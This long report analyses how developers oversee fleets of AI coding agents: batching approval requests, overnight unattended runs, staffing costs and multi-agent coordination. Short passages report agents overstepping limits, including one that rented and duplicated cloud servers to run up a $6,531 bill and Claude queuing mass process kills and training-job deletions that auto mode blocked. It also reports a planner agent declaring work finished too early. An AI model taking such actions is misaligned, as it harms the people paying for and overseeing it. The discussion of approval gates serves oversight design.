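Related requests make much better batches than unrelated ones. An agent can create a related batch by asking all its questions at once. In *ClarEval* (2026), a test of how coding agents clarify vague instructions, GPT-5-Coder tended to do this and averaged about 1.5 turns of questions. Qwen2.5-Coder was competitive at working out what to ask but spread its questions over 2.4 turns. If each switch of attention takes 3 minutes, asking in fewer turns saves nearly 3 minutes per task. But an agent can combine two questions only if it anticipates both and the second doesn't depend on the answer to the first.

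### How long switching takes

The 3 minutes are an assumption, and measurements of the time lost to switching vary widely. Laboratory figures are a few seconds or less. In *Opportune moments for task interruptions*, people took about half a second longer on a step when they had just returned to the task. In *The Impact of a Mnemonic Acronym on Learning and Performing*, people needed 2.1 seconds to resume after a short interruption and 4.2 after a long one. If s were 4 seconds and r a minute, batching could raise the cap by 7% at most. But the tasks in these studies consisted of steps lasting a few seconds, so people had very little to recall.

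The figures are far larger for office work. For *Disruption and Recovery of Computing Tasks*, Iqbal and Horvitz (2007) logged the computer activity of 27 people at Microsoft for two weeks. Participants switched to their email within 15 seconds of 41% of email alerts, and to their messages within 15 seconds of 71% of instant-message alerts. After an email alert, they took an average of nine and a half minutes to return to any program they had left, and about 16 more to properly resume the task. For instant messages, the averages were 8 and about 11 minutes.

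If s were 16 minutes, batching could in principle raise the cap seventeenfold. That estimate is too high, because some very long delays pulled the averages up and people also moved between other programs while getting back to work. The 16 minutes also measure the delay in returning to one's own work, and a developer who only answers agents has no such work to return to. Iqbal and Horvitz found that people returned sooner to windows that had stayed mostly visible than to windows hidden behind others, so a screen that keeps each agent's task in view may reduce s without batching.

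*The Cost of Interrupted Work* (Mark, Gudith and Klocke, 2008) casts doubt on whether interruptions slow people down. In its experiment, 48 people answered a manager's emails while a "supervisor" phoned or messaged them with questions about every two minutes. Excluding the time spent on the questions, interrupted people finished in 20.3 to 20.6 minutes, compared with 22.8 for uninterrupted people, and made no more errors. Finishing times were about the same whether or not the questions related to the emails. Interrupted people seem to have compensated by working faster and writing less, but they rated their stress at 9 or more on a 20-point scale, compared with 6.9 without interruptions.

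Answering short emails for twenty minutes takes less context than supervising several coding agents, so the result doesn't show that s is zero for a developer. But it suggests that part of the harm from constant requests is strain that wouldn't appear in a time log.

A randomised trial of batching supports the same conclusion. Fitz, Kushlev and colleagues (2019), in *Batching smartphone notifications can improve well-being*, assigned 237 people to get their phone notifications as usual, in batches or never. Those who got three batches a day felt more attentive, more productive and less stressed than those who got notifications as usual. These results all come from daily diaries, and a summary of the trial, *Batching Notifications Can Improve Attention, Well-Being, and Productivity*, acknowledges that it included no objective measure of learning. The diary reports also don't provide a value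 for s, and a phone notification seldom keeps anything waiting until someone reads it.

### What agents lose while a batch fills

Blocked agents sit idle while the developer waits for more requests to arrive. Suppose six agents make blocking requests and run for 20 minutes on average between stops, with the same irregular timing as in the machine-repair model. If the developer waits until all six have stopped, the last one stops after about 49 minutes on average, and answering the batch takes another 9. The agents get six answers every 58 minutes, about half the 12 an hour they would get if the developer answered each request as it came.

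Batching works better if the developer never waits for requests to accumulate. The developer answers whatever has arrived, then takes everything that arrived in the meantime as the next batch. If every answer takes the same time, six agents would get about 13.8 answers an hour, compared with 12.8 when the developer answers one request at a time. The gain is small because the average batch contains only 1.3 requests. With twelve agents, the average batch grows to 2.3 requests and the rate to about 25 answers an hour, well above the cap of 15 for answering one at a time. Batching therefore helps most when the developer is overloaded. Both calculations assume that the requests in a batch share all of the switching time and that agents restart when the developer has finished the batch.

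Agents lose less time if their requests are non-blocking, which means they can work on other tasks while they wait. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes how a system can support such requests. The system stores the complete request and gives the agent a reference number. When the approver answers, the system resumes the action from where it stopped, with exactly the same parameters. But a command that made sense when the agent requested it could do damage by then if another agent has rewritten the files it acts on.

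Even small batches can keep a backlog from growing. Six non-blocking agents send 18 requests an hour. The developer can answer 15 an hour one at a time, or up to 24 in pairs. Agents that keep searching while they wait will also withdraw some of their questions. Two searches would settle 45% of the questions, given the probabilities from Wang and colleagues used earlier.

An agent with no separate work may instead assume the person will approve and continue the same task. The expected loss is the chance of rejection multiplied by the amount of work the agent does on that assumption. Since users reject 39% of Claude Code's plans, an agent that worked for an hour on an unapproved plan would waste about 23 minutes on average, if a rejection meant starting again. With the 3% rejection rate for commands, the loss would be under two minutes, although an agent often can't continue without a command's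 output. Leaving a plan waiting in a batch is therefore a bad idea.

### Whether people read large batches carefully

No trial published in 2025 or 2026 seems to have compared approving AI agents' actions in batches with approving them one at a time. The closest evidence comes from code review, where a reviewer accepts or rejects changes to several files together.

Reviewers are less likely to comment on a given file when a pull request contains more files. *Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) analysed 330,343 pull requests from 182 projects and found that each additional file reduced a given file's odds of getting a comment by 8.7%. At that rate, ten additional files cut the odds by about 60%. Reviewers may read a file carefully without commenting on it, so this measures visible activity rather than attention.

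Reviewers also miss some defects more often when the file is near the end of the list. *First Come First Served* (2022) reports an experiment in which 106 people reviewed a change with two planted defects in different files. The odds of finding one defect were 64% lower when its file came last instead of first, but position made no difference for the other. The affected defects may be those that take more effort to see.

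Rahman and colleagues' data on later bug fixes complicate these findings, which suggest that the smallest batch is the safest. They took files that developers changed again in the next pull request and counted how many of those changes fixed bugs. The share was over 60% when the original pull request had two or three files, 35% when it had ten, and over 59% when it had more than twenty. They suggest that a reviewer of a very small change may lack the context to judge it. Another possibility is that developers make many tiny changes to code that is already causing trouble. The association with size was weak overall, so these figures are not a good reason to aim for ten files.

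Combining changes may not save time either. *The effects of change decomposition on code review* (di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment in which 14 people reviewed a single pull request that mixed two changes, and another 14 reviewed the same changes as two consecutive pull requests.

| | One combined pull request | Two separate ones |
|---|---|---|
| Average review time | 14.2 minutes | 13.4 minutes |
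| Defects found | 20 | 17 |
| False alarms | 6 | 1 |
| Suggested improvements | 7 | 19 |

Only the difference in false alarms was statistically significant, and with 28 people the experiment could have missed moderate effects on the other measures. Both groups did all their reviewing in one sitting, so both avoided the effort of getting started repeatedly. Merging the two decisions into one produced no visible further saving. For agents' requests, this favours collecting ten requests in one session and deciding each separately over offering a button that approves all ten.

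If one request in a hundred is dangerous, a batch of twenty contains at least one dangerous request 18% of the time. If the reviewer can only accept or reject the whole batch, blocking a dangerous request also holds up the harmless ones, which is a reason to let it through. A reviewer who doesn't notice the dangerous request approves all twenty with one click.

Very large code changes seem to get worse reviews. *Does Code Review Speed Matter for Practitioners?* (2023) cites research in which larger changes made every measure of review effectiveness worse, and *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites a study in which the share of useful comments fell as a change touched more files. These findings don't show how fast attention falls over a list of agents' requests, which are usually shorter than code changes and less connected to one another.

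### The best batch size

The best size balances the saving in switching against the costs of delay and inattention. Let w be the cost of holding one request until the next one arrives. Let h be the extra damage to expect from reading a request one place later in the batch. If both are in minutes of the developer's time, then

cost per request = r + s/b + (w + h) × (b − 1)/2

The factor (b − 1)/2 appears because the first request in a batch waits for b − 1 others and the last waits for none, while the last has b − 1 requests ahead of it and the first has none. The cost is lowest at

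best b = √(2s / (w + h))

Approving requests in pairs rather than one at a time saves s/2 per request in switching but adds (w + h)/2 in delay and risk. The best batch size is therefore one whenever s is no more than w + h, the delay and risk added by one more request.

The table uses made-up costs for a developer who gets a request every 200 seconds, or 18 an hour, with s = 3. In the first three rows, delaying a request by a minute costs a tenth as much as a minute of the developer's time. Each later position in the batch raises the chance of a serious mistake by 0.1 percentage points.

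| Situation | w | h | Best batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents have other work, mistakes cost almost nothing | 0.33 | 0 | 4 |
| The same, but a mistake costs 10 hours | 0.33 | 0.6 | 3 |
| The same, but a mistake costs 100 hours | 0.33 | 6 | 1 |
| A minute's delay costs as much as a minute of the developer's time | 3.33 | 0 | 1 |

The formula leaves out the time requests wait while the developer reads the others, and it doesn't show whether the developer can keep up. With a cap of 15 an hour, the developer can't answer 18 requests one at a time. In the last row, answering in pairs solves this and costs only 4% more per request. In the row above it, pairs cost over 40% more, so the organisation would do better to reduce the number of requests or add a second person.

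### Four ways to cover many actions

A single agent that stops at every request can't fill a batch, because it doesn't make its second request until someone has answered the first. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) describes a prototype in which a supply-chain application with five agents reached an average of 9.3 review points per run. A script approved them all. A person who took 4 minutes over each would need about 37 minutes per run. If each request depended on the one before, the person couldn't batch them and would have to approve actions in advance or check them afterwards.

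| Form of approval | What the person sees | What the person can no longer prevent |
|---|---|---|
| A plan in advance | The intended steps, before there are any results | Harm from details the plan left out, or from steps that depart from it |
| A rule for a class of actions | A description of the class, but no particular action | Any harmful action that fits the rule, until someone changes it |
| Fixed review sessions | The actual requests, some of them hours old | Lost time, and work that agents have already built on a guess |
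| The finished pull request only | The changes to the code | Anything the agent did outside the code, such as deleting data or sending a message |

**Plans.** Reviewing a plan lets a person reject a bad approach before the agent spends time on it. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* describes a proposed system, ACE, in which a person approves an abstract plan once instead of approving each step. Devin, a commercial coding agent, asks for approval of a plan and then of the pull request. The second approval covers some of what the plan left out, but it comes after the agent has acted. A very detailed plan would leave out less but take longer to read, so r would rise as the number of approvals fell.

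**Rules.** A rule saves the most time, since a person makes one decision and may never see the actions it covers. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends applying rules in a fixed order. The system first blocks everything on a list of forbidden actions, then approves everything on a list of low-risk ones and sends the rest to a person. The lists group actions by whether anyone can undo them and how much damage they could do. If the categories are too broad, the system blocks safe actions, but very narrow categories are a burden to maintain.

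Rules apply to one action at a time, so they can miss danger that lies in a sequence. In Luo and Leon-Garcia's example, an agent reads a database, which may be fine, and then sends a message outside the company, which could leak what it read. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) proposes an approval screen for such cases that links each request to the agent's earlier actions and shows their combined effect, instead of listing them by time. A batch of one agent's related actions can also be easier to judge than the same actions one by one, because the reviewer sees the sequence as a whole.

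A developer who reviews requests in fixed sessions can still stop each action, provided nothing runs until they decide. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) advises that an agent should pause if nobody answers. It also recommends describing each action in plain language and marking it green, yellow or red according to how hard it would be to undo. The developer could then read the red requests first, while still fresh, and separately from the others. Products may differ, since Luo and Leon-Garcia know of no commonly adopted standard for what a reviewer sees or how an agent resumes.

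**Finished work.** If people review only the pull request, the whole task arrives as one batch, and they may not read it. Osmani (2026) cites Faros AI data on 22,000 developers in *Agentic Code Review*. As their teams went from low to high use of AI, the median duration of a review rose by 441.5%, and the number of pull requests merged without review rose by 31.3%. Faros sells products in this market, as Osmani points out, and teams that adopt AI heavily may differ in other ways. Osmani has agents sort batches of incoming pull requests, which could reduce the work of reviewing, but someone must still decide how much to trust the sorting.

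### How far the cap rises and which requests cannot wait

Batches of two to four seem reasonable for most requests in the examples above. If the requests share all of the switching time, batches of four raise the cap from 15 to about 34 requests an hour. If they come from unrelated tasks and share only a third of it, pairs raise the cap to 17 and batches of four to 18.5. A developer with several independent agents is probably closer to the lower figures, so batching would perhaps raise the limit on agents running at once from five to about six. Plans and rules can raise the limit much further because they remove requests altogether, but then the person no longer sees each action before it happens.

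Some requests should skip the batch. An expired login that has stopped the whole fleet should be handled immediately because a single answer restarts every agent. An agent should also get an immediate answer when the rest of its task depends on a choice between two designs and it has nothing else to do, especially late in the afternoon, when the next session may be the following morning. Requests from an agent repairing a live service are also urgent because users are without the service until the repair is done.

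If an agent asks to do something irreversible, such as deleting a database, the developer should decide on that request separately from the others. It can usually still wait until four o'clock without much harm.

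## Running through nights and weekends

A request for approval that arrives just after the developer leaves on Friday waits until Monday morning. A week has 168 hours, and someone who works nine to five on weekdays is there for 40 of them. An agent that never had to wait for this person could run 4.2 times as long as one that runs only during those 40 hours.

The developer's absence consists of four weeknights of 16 hours and one weekend of 64. A request that falls at a random moment in a gap waits half the length of the gap on average, and the chance that it falls there is the gap's share of the week. If the developer answers at once during working hours, then

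average wait = (4 × 16²/2 + 64²/2) / 168 = 15.2 hours

The 76% of requests that come outside working hours wait 20 hours on average. Weekends account for 80% of all the waiting, so a brief check of the queue helps most then. If the developer checked it at 9 a.m. on Saturday and Sunday, the average wait across all requests would fall from 15.2 hours to 7.2.

### How one request ends a night

An agent that makes blocking requests stops at the first one until someone answers. If it asks for a login at seven in the evening and nobody replies until nine on the next working morning, it waits 14 hours, or 62 on a Friday.

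Let T be the average number of hours an agent runs between requests. If requests are equally likely at any moment, the chance that the agent is still running t hours after the developer leaves is e^(−t/T). Adding up this chance over the night gives

average hours run in a night = T(1 − e^(−16/T))

The weekend calculation uses 64 hours instead of 16. The table also gives the weekly total, ignoring the time agents spend waiting for answers during the day. The last column compares that total with the 168 hours in a week.

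| Running time between requests | Hours run per night | Hours run per weekend | Hours run per week | Gain from never stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 0.3 | 0.3 | 42 | 4.0 times |
| 2 hours | 2.0 | 2.0 | 50 | 3.4 times |
| 8 hours | 6.9 | 8.0 | 76 | 2.2 times |
| 16 hours | 10.1 | 15.7 | 96 | 1.7 times |
| 48 hours | 13.6 | 35.3 | 130 | 1.3 times |
| 160 hours | 15.2 | 52.7 | 154 | 1.1 times |

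An agent that needs a person every 2 hours on average sits idle for about 14 of the 16 hours overnight. One that needs a person every 16 hours has only a 37% chance of running until morning. An agent would have to go about 75 hours between requests to run for 90% of the night on average.

Removing most of the requests is therefore not enough. Vorwerck describes a prototype that Kai Zhou, an engineer at the driverless-vehicle company Nuro, built before auto mode existed. A small model approved the routine 90% of actions and sent anything sensitive to a person on Slack. An agent that had needed approval every minute would now need it every ten minutes. That helps a lot during the day, but an agent left alone at 5 p.m. would on average stop at 5:10 p.m. Auto mode removes many more requests, but it also returns to manual approval after repeated blocks, so an agent can still stall overnight.

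An agent wastes less of the night if it moves on to other work when a task stalls. If each task stalls after 2 hours on average and a scheduler then starts the next one, the agent works for all 16 hours and starts about nine tasks. But in the morning the developer finds eight unfinished tasks, each waiting for an answer to a question. Answering all eight takes about half an hour at 4 minutes each.

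### When the extra hours help

If work divides into independent tasks, unattended agents can do it at any time. Four agents running through an eight-hour day do as much as two running through a 16-hour night, and they finish by five in the afternoon. Running agents overnight matters most when adding more agents during the day can't replace the night hours.

One such case is a long job in which every step depends on the one before. If the job takes 40 hours, an agent that starts at 9 a.m. on Monday and runs only during an eight-hour working day finishes at 5 p.m. on Friday. An agent that runs without stopping finishes at 1 a.m. on Wednesday. Anthropic's advice on long-running scientific work gives the example of tracing an error through a chain of connected calculations. This may suit a single agent working in sequence better than a team, because a fault in one calculation can show up much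 further along the chain.

Deadlines can make night and weekend hours valuable, and so can events that happen at night, such as an update that breaks the tests at three in the morning. If such events are spread evenly over the week, about three quarters of them happen outside working hours. Running agents at night also uses computers that would otherwise be idle, and a machine the organisation already owns costs little more when it is busy.

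The extra hours are worth much less if reviewers are already fully occupied. A developer who spends 40 minutes reviewing each result can review twelve a day. If the daytime agents already produce twelve, ten more every weeknight add 50 to the queue in a week, or about four days of reviewing. While those results wait, other people keep changing the project, so some of the results will no longer fit it.

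Many people don't need agents to run overnight. The median OpenAI worker's 2.5 hours of agent work a day would fit into a morning. Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at the software company Gusto, wanted fewer prompts rather than longer runs. He told Vorwerck that tasks such as investigating devices and auditing logs come in bursts of about twenty minutes.

### Nuro's research agents

Nuro has agents run experiments on its driving software overnight. They study cases the software failed to detect, draft a proposal, run experiments and keep revising based on the results. Zhou started one experiment at 10 pm that ran until 5 am and produced three pull requests. Another team uses agents to reduce a program's memory use.

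In both cases the agent can measure whether a change helped, so it doesn't have to ask a person. In a job advertisement for the team that builds this system, Nuro describes agents that form a hypothesis, launch an experiment, evaluate the result and then either propose a change or discard the idea. People still review the pull requests.

Zhou credits auto mode with making this possible. Nuro had considered it too dangerous to skip permissions entirely, so without auto mode its agents would have stopped for approval soon after everyone left. But the evidence is one good night, described in a customer story that Anthropic published. The story leaves out how often the agents stall, how many of their pull requests Nuro merges and what the experiments cost.

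### A fleet on a Mac mini

*I Let Agents Run Eight Repos for Five Months* (Holloran, 2026) describes a much smaller operation in more detail. Holloran, a web developer, uses a Mac mini to start a Claude Code session at 01:05, 06:05, 11:05, 16:05 and 21:05 every day. Claude Code works on eight repositories, from a blog to several web applications with databases. In each session, it first repairs any project whose main version fails its tests, then fixes pull requests with failing tests, responds to Holloran's review comments and works through open issues. Of the 35 sessions each week, 25 start outside the hours of nine to five on weekdays.

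Holloran kept the approval steps but placed them where they rarely stop the agents. The agents have their own account, which can open pull requests but can't approve or merge them. They ask for a review only after every automatic check has passed. When Holloran needs to make a decision, the session adds a question to a numbered list in a file, and the affected task waits for an answer. Other tasks can continue in the meantime, so a question at two in the morning need not stop work for the rest of the night.

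One session in November opened 36 pull requests, and Holloran merged 33 of them within a few hours. If that took four hours, each merged request got about seven minutes on average. Some of the fleet's regular work is small, such as updating outside libraries, so seven minutes may often be enough. Holloran chose this session because its volume was surprising, and doesn't give a five-month total or a count of faults found after merging. A large enough fleet could also have opened the same 36 during the day. For one developer, the main benefit of running agents overnight is probably that features requested in the evening are ready to review the next day.

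Besides gates, Holloran lists logins that failed silently and a version-control program that hung as things that could stop this fleet. When nobody is there, such a fault can waste as much time as an unanswered request. Starting a fresh session every four or five hours should limit that loss, unless the same fault stops the next session too.

### Delayed processing at half price

Model providers charge less for work that can wait. They price models by the token, a word or part of a word, and halve the price when a customer submits requests as a batch and accepts a delay. Anthropic's *Pricing*, OpenAI's *Flagship models* and Google's price list give these prices per million tokens:

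| Model | Normal price, input / output | Batch price, input / output |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 | $4 / $20 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 / $40 | $4 / $20 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, until 31 December 2026 | $0.75 / $3.75 | $0.375 / $1.875 |

Google's prices for this model double in January, but the discount stays at 50%. OpenAI aims to finish a batch within 24 hours. If it misses that deadline, it cancels the unfinished requests and charges for the completed ones. Google's *Batch Mode in the Gemini API* also gives a turnaround time of up to 24 hours. For some models, OpenAI offers smaller discounts on background requests with shorter time limits: 40% for eight hours and 30% for two.

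These discounts suit large sets of separate requests, such as summarising a thousand documents, but not agents, because each of an agent's steps depends on the previous result. If every step took the full eight hours, an agent would take two steps in a night. Many steps will finish sooner, but users can't count on that. Anthropic offers no batch discount on its hosted agents, which it describes as interactive.

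The discount also shrinks when requests have to be retried. tianpan.co's *Your AI Workload Has a Nighttime* (2026) recommends adding the cost of full-price retries to the batch bill, then dividing the total by the number of completed, validated results. If one request in five fails and succeeds on a full-price retry, each useful result costs 70% of the normal request price, not 50%.

For ordinary agent sessions, the saving may be too small to matter. In Anthropic's example, an hour of coding with Claude Opus 5.5 costs $0.58, of which $0.50 is for tokens and $0.08 for running time. Sixteen such hours cost $9.28, and halving the token price would save only $4. Heavy sessions can cost far more. Anthropic doesn't charge for running time while an agent waits for a confirmation, so a night spent waiting for approval adds almost nothing to the fees, but the organisation loses the time.

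### What it costs to keep a person available

An organisation can also keep its approval gates and have someone answer requests at night. Suppose five agents each need a 4-minute answer after every 2 hours of work. They could run for at most 80 agent-hours in a 16-hour night. The table assumes a person's time costs $100 an hour and being on call costs $10 an hour, plus the time spent answering. Both rates are illustrative, and neither includes extra pay for night work.

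| Arrangement | Agent-hours run | Staff cost per night | Cost per extra agent-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody answers until morning | 10 | $0 | – |
| The developer checks once, at 11 pm | 19 | $32 | $3 |
| Half an hour more preparation per agent, so that each runs 16 hours between requests | 51 | $250 | $6 |
| Someone on call starts answering after 15 minutes | 69 | $390 | $7 |
| Colleagues in other time zones answer, taking 7 minutes each time | 75 | $435 | $7 |
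| Two people work eight-hour shifts | 77 | $1,600 | $24 |

Checking the agents once at 11 pm nearly doubles their running time, because each stalled agent then runs for another 2 hours on average. This is the cheapest option, and it lets the person who set the tasks make the decisions. But the agents still sit idle for most of the night unless they can already run for many hours.

**Preparation.** The developer can try to settle the questions before leaving, by supplying logins, choosing between designs and listing tasks that don't depend on one another. Anthropic advises people to spend most of their time on the instructions for such runs. It also recommends a progress file and a "test oracle", a trusted reference the agent can check its results against. The half hour in the table is a guess, and some questions come up only after the work starts.

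The five agents would call on-call staff about 35 times in a night, or once every 28 minutes, so nobody could sleep through the shift. If each agent ran for 16 hours between requests, there would still be about five calls. On-call cover therefore works best for a few urgent requests, with the rest left until morning. Someone who has just woken up may also judge a dangerous command poorly.

**Other time zones.** Three offices eight hours apart can cover Monday to Friday without anyone working at night, but they leave 48 hours uncovered at the weekend, so the average wait is 6.9 hours. The 7 minutes in the table include time for a colleague to learn what the task is about. The cost figure applies if colleagues have other work to do between requests and the organisation already has those offices.

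Covering one post for all 168 hours of the week takes 4.2 full-time people, before holidays and sickness. Some companies already pay for night cover where a person must be present. Nuro, for example, has advertised for people to operate its test vehicles from 10 pm to 6:30 am, five nights a week. Requests from five coding agents would occupy night staff for only 16% of their time. Sharing the staff among 20 agents would considerably lower the cost per agent-hour.

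Even when people work shifts to cover the approvals, each added agent-hour costs about a quarter as much as an hour of the developer's time. Staff cost alone is therefore a weak reason to remove approval gates at night, if requests are rare and someone can use the results. Frequent permission prompts are more expensive to cover. If each agent needed a 15-second answer after every 45 seconds of work, one person could keep at most three running, at about $33 per agent-hour.

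### Losses while nobody is looking

A fault that begins at a random moment goes unnoticed for 15.2 hours on average if the only person who would spot it works nine to five on weekdays. The damage depends on how fast the loss grows.

InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026) describes a case from May. Someone gave an agent full access to an Amazon cloud account and a deadline for scanning DN42, a network run by hobbyists. The agent rented five large servers with supporting equipment, then duplicated the set-up several times. The person found out a day later, when Amazon charged their card $6,531, which it later reduced to $1,894. Community members estimated that a server costing $5 a month could have done the job.

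Checking on the agent earlier would probably have saved a disproportionate amount of money. If the agent added copies at a steady rate, the total bill grew with the square of the time, so stopping it after half a day would have cut the bill by three quarters. But the person would have had to check the servers directly, because Amazon's billing data can lag by up to 24 hours and its budget alerts use the same data. Amazon's activity logs record a new server within minutes. InfoQ recommends setting up alerts based on those logs, and blocking expensive server types before the agent starts.

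*One Unattended Claude Loop Cost a Developer $6,000 Overnight* describes a second case, which involved no mistaken purchase. A developer had Claude check for activity on pull requests every 30 minutes. The loop ran 46 times over 26 hours on an expensive model, and a long analysis left open in another session added to the bill. The account is second-hand, and 26 hours is longer than the "overnight" in its title, so the details are less certain than in the Amazon case.

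Some damage happens too quickly for periodic checks to prevent. Anthropic reports that during a long internal session, Claude tried to stop processes across about two thousand groups of running programs. It had also queued deletions that would have shut down training jobs on hundreds of graphics processors. Auto mode flagged the commands before they ran. A person checking every hour would probably have been too late, so actions like these must be reviewed before they run, even at night.

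A fixed spending limit can do the same job without a person. A manager named Jenkins told Fortune (2026) about paying for AI sessions from an account that automatically added $1,000 whenever it ran out. Jenkins didn't notice until seeing the total. Without the automatic top-up, the sessions would have stopped the first time the account was empty. Holloran's script checks usage meters before starting each session. A limit set too low can also waste a night, but the limit doesn't need to be tight. If a normal night costs about $10 per agent, a $50 limit leaves room for a heavy night and would have kept either of these bills below 1% of its actual size.

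## How large unattended fleets divide and check their work

A person who supervises several agents assigns tasks, notices when two agents are about to duplicate work, catches mistakes and combines the results. An unattended fleet needs another way to do these things, and sometimes a folder of text files and a good set of tests are enough.

### Sixteen agents and a compiler

Carlini, in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, describes how 16 agents at Anthropic wrote a compiler, a program that turns source code into instructions for a processor, in early 2026. Each agent ran with permission prompts switched off, in a container that kept it apart from the rest of the machine. It repeated the same steps:

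1. Copy the current code from a shared repository.
2. Choose a task and claim it by adding a text file to a shared folder. If two agents claim the same task, the version-control program Git rejects the second claim, and that agent picks another.
3. Do the work and test it.
4. Fetch the other agents' changes, merge them with its own, upload the result and delete the claim.
5. Start a new session in a fresh container, with only the project's notes and progress files to go on.

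No agent directed the others. Each usually took the next most obvious problem.

In two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, the fleet produced 100,000 lines of code for just under $20,000. If all 16 agents ran the whole time, the cost was about $3.70 per agent-hour. The compiler could build the Linux operating system for three kinds of processor, and it passed 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites. But it relied on GCC, an established compiler, for one stage of starting Linux on a PC, and the programs it compiled ran less efficiently than those GCC produces with all optimisation switched off. Carlini tried hard to fix several such faults, but new features and repairs kept breaking code that had already worked.

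Most of Carlini's effort went into the tests, because the agents would work towards whatever passed the tests. When the agents began breaking working features, Carlini added automatic checks that blocked such changes. Agents would also spend hours running tests if left alone, so Carlini added a quick option that ran a random 1% or 10% of them. Each agent ran a different sample, so the fleet as a whole still covered everything.

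### Work that cannot be split

While hundreds of separate tests were failing, each agent could fix a different bug. But the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, was one large job, so every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes. As a result, 16 agents were no better than one.

Amdahl's law, which limited the speed-up when part of the work had to go through a developer, applies here too. The share that limits the fleet is now the work that has to happen in sequence, whoever does it. Suppose a project takes one agent 100 hours, and a tenth of it must be done in sequence. A fleet of n agents then needs 10 + 90/n hours:

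| Agents | Hours needed | Speed-up | Speed-up if only a hundredth is sequential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 32.5 | 3.1 | 3.9 |
| 16 | 15.6 | 6.4 | 13.9 |
| 100 | 10.9 | 9.2 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 10.1 | 9.9 | 91 |
| No limit | 10 | 10 | 100 |

No fleet can finish this project more than ten times as fast as one agent. Going from 100 agents to 1,000 saves about 49 minutes, and finding a way to split more of the work would save far more time.

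Carlini found a way to divide work on the kernel among the agents. A new test compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with the agents' compiler. If the kernel then failed, the fault lay in the files the agents' compiler had handled. Each agent could therefore look for a different bug in different files, although some faults appeared only when two particular files were combined.

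The law assumes that the rest of the work divides evenly and that coordination takes no time, so real fleets do worse than it predicts. It also limits only how soon one project finishes, so an organisation with ten unrelated projects can still run ten fleets.

### Locks and planners

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, ran much larger fleets at about the same time. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes one that wrote a web browser with over a million lines of code in about a week.

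Cursor's first design had also used equal agents that claimed their own tasks, but they did so through a single shared file that each agent had to lock before changing. Agents held the lock too long or failed to release it, and 20 agents got about as much done as two or three. Carlini's agents probably avoided this problem because each task had its own claim file, so claiming one task didn't block claims on the others.

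Even without the locks, no agent was responsible for the whole browser, so they all made small, safe changes and left the hard parts alone. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) similarly reports that agents work together efficiently when one can use another like a tool, with clear inputs and outputs, but struggle as peers with no clear hierarchy.

Cursor then tried putting a single agent in charge of planning, handing out tasks, reviewing and merging. This agent stopped at random, did the work itself and declared the project finished too early. Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases* describes the design that replaced it. A planner is responsible for the whole goal and writes no code. It can give part of the goal to another planner, which can divide it again. Each worker takes one task, works on its own copy of the code and never communicates with other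 workers. When it finishes, it sends its planner a report that includes any concerns and departures from the plan, and the planner uses the report to choose the next tasks.

For a while, Cursor used an additional agent to check and merge every worker's output. Cursor removed it because hundreds of workers were waiting for it, which shows that a single reviewer can become a bottleneck even when it is an agent rather than a person.

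Requiring every change to be free of errors caused similar trouble. One typo could stop the whole fleet, and many agents would rush to fix it and get in each other's way. Cursor let small errors through and relied on other agents to fix them soon. The number of errors stayed low and steady, but Lin thinks such a project needs a final clean-up before release.

Lin told Willison in an interview that about 2,000 agents ran at once at the peak. Most runs peaked at several hundred agents on one large machine, where the disk became the limit because so many agents were compiling the browser at the same time. Dividing the browser into self-contained packages made a later run several times faster.

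The browser mostly ran, but Cursor never meant it for outside users. Some agents imported libraries they were supposed to replace, and an early version's design couldn't be extended into a full browser. Lin blames the instructions for both problems, since the agents followed vague instructions as faithfully as good ones.

### The same database, built twice

Lin's *Agent swarms and the new model economics* provides the best evidence on how much coordination matters. Cursor gave its old and new fleets the same models and time limit to rebuild SQLite, a widely used database program, from its 835-page manual, without its source code or internet access. The table compares the runs that used the model Grok 4.5. A commit is a saved set of changes, and a merge conflict arises when two agents' changes to a file clash.

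| | Old fleet | New fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Commits in about two hours | 68,000 | About 1,000 |
| Merge conflicts | Over 70,000 before Cursor paused it | Under 1,000 in four hours |
| Conflicts in the worst file | 7,771 | 47 |
| Packages in the project | 54, including three for SQL | 9 |

The old fleet looked far busier, but much of its activity was agents undoing or repeating each other's work. Planners that didn't know about each other built the same component in different ways. In the new fleet, planners have to make sure that each design question is settled in only one part of the project, and agents record decisions in shared documents.

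Workers had also handled conflicts badly, usually by overwriting the other agent's change or abandoning their own. A neutral agent now resolves them. If a file grows so large that everyone needs to edit it, a worker can flag it, and the system blocks further changes until another agent splits it.

Cursor scored the results on millions of test queries hidden from the agents. After four hours, the new fleet's runs passed between 73% and 85% of them, depending on the models, while the old fleet's passed between 11% and 77%. All the new runs eventually reached 100%. With Claude Fable 5 as the planner, both fleets reached 100%, but the old fleet's database engine had 64,305 lines of code and the new fleet's had 9,908.

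The new fleet's runs cost between $1,339 and $10,565. The cheapest run used Claude Opus 4.8 for planning and Cursor's Composer 2.5 for the workers, which cost $411 in total. When GPT-5.5 did both jobs, the workers alone cost $9,373. The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* puts the cost of using Fable 5 for everything at $20,057, although Cursor checked the quality of that run only informally.

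Cursor was testing its own product, and its figures appear to come from one run of each kind. SQLite also suits agents unusually well. Few projects start with 835 pages of precise description, and SQLite's public source code was very likely in the models' training data.

Agents have also done large jobs on software that people use. The Decoder reports that 64 copies of an early version of Fable 5 did most of the rewriting of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, in another programming language. They wrote over a million lines in 11 days for about $165,000. In a rewrite, agents can check the new program against the old one.

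### A thousand agents on one proof

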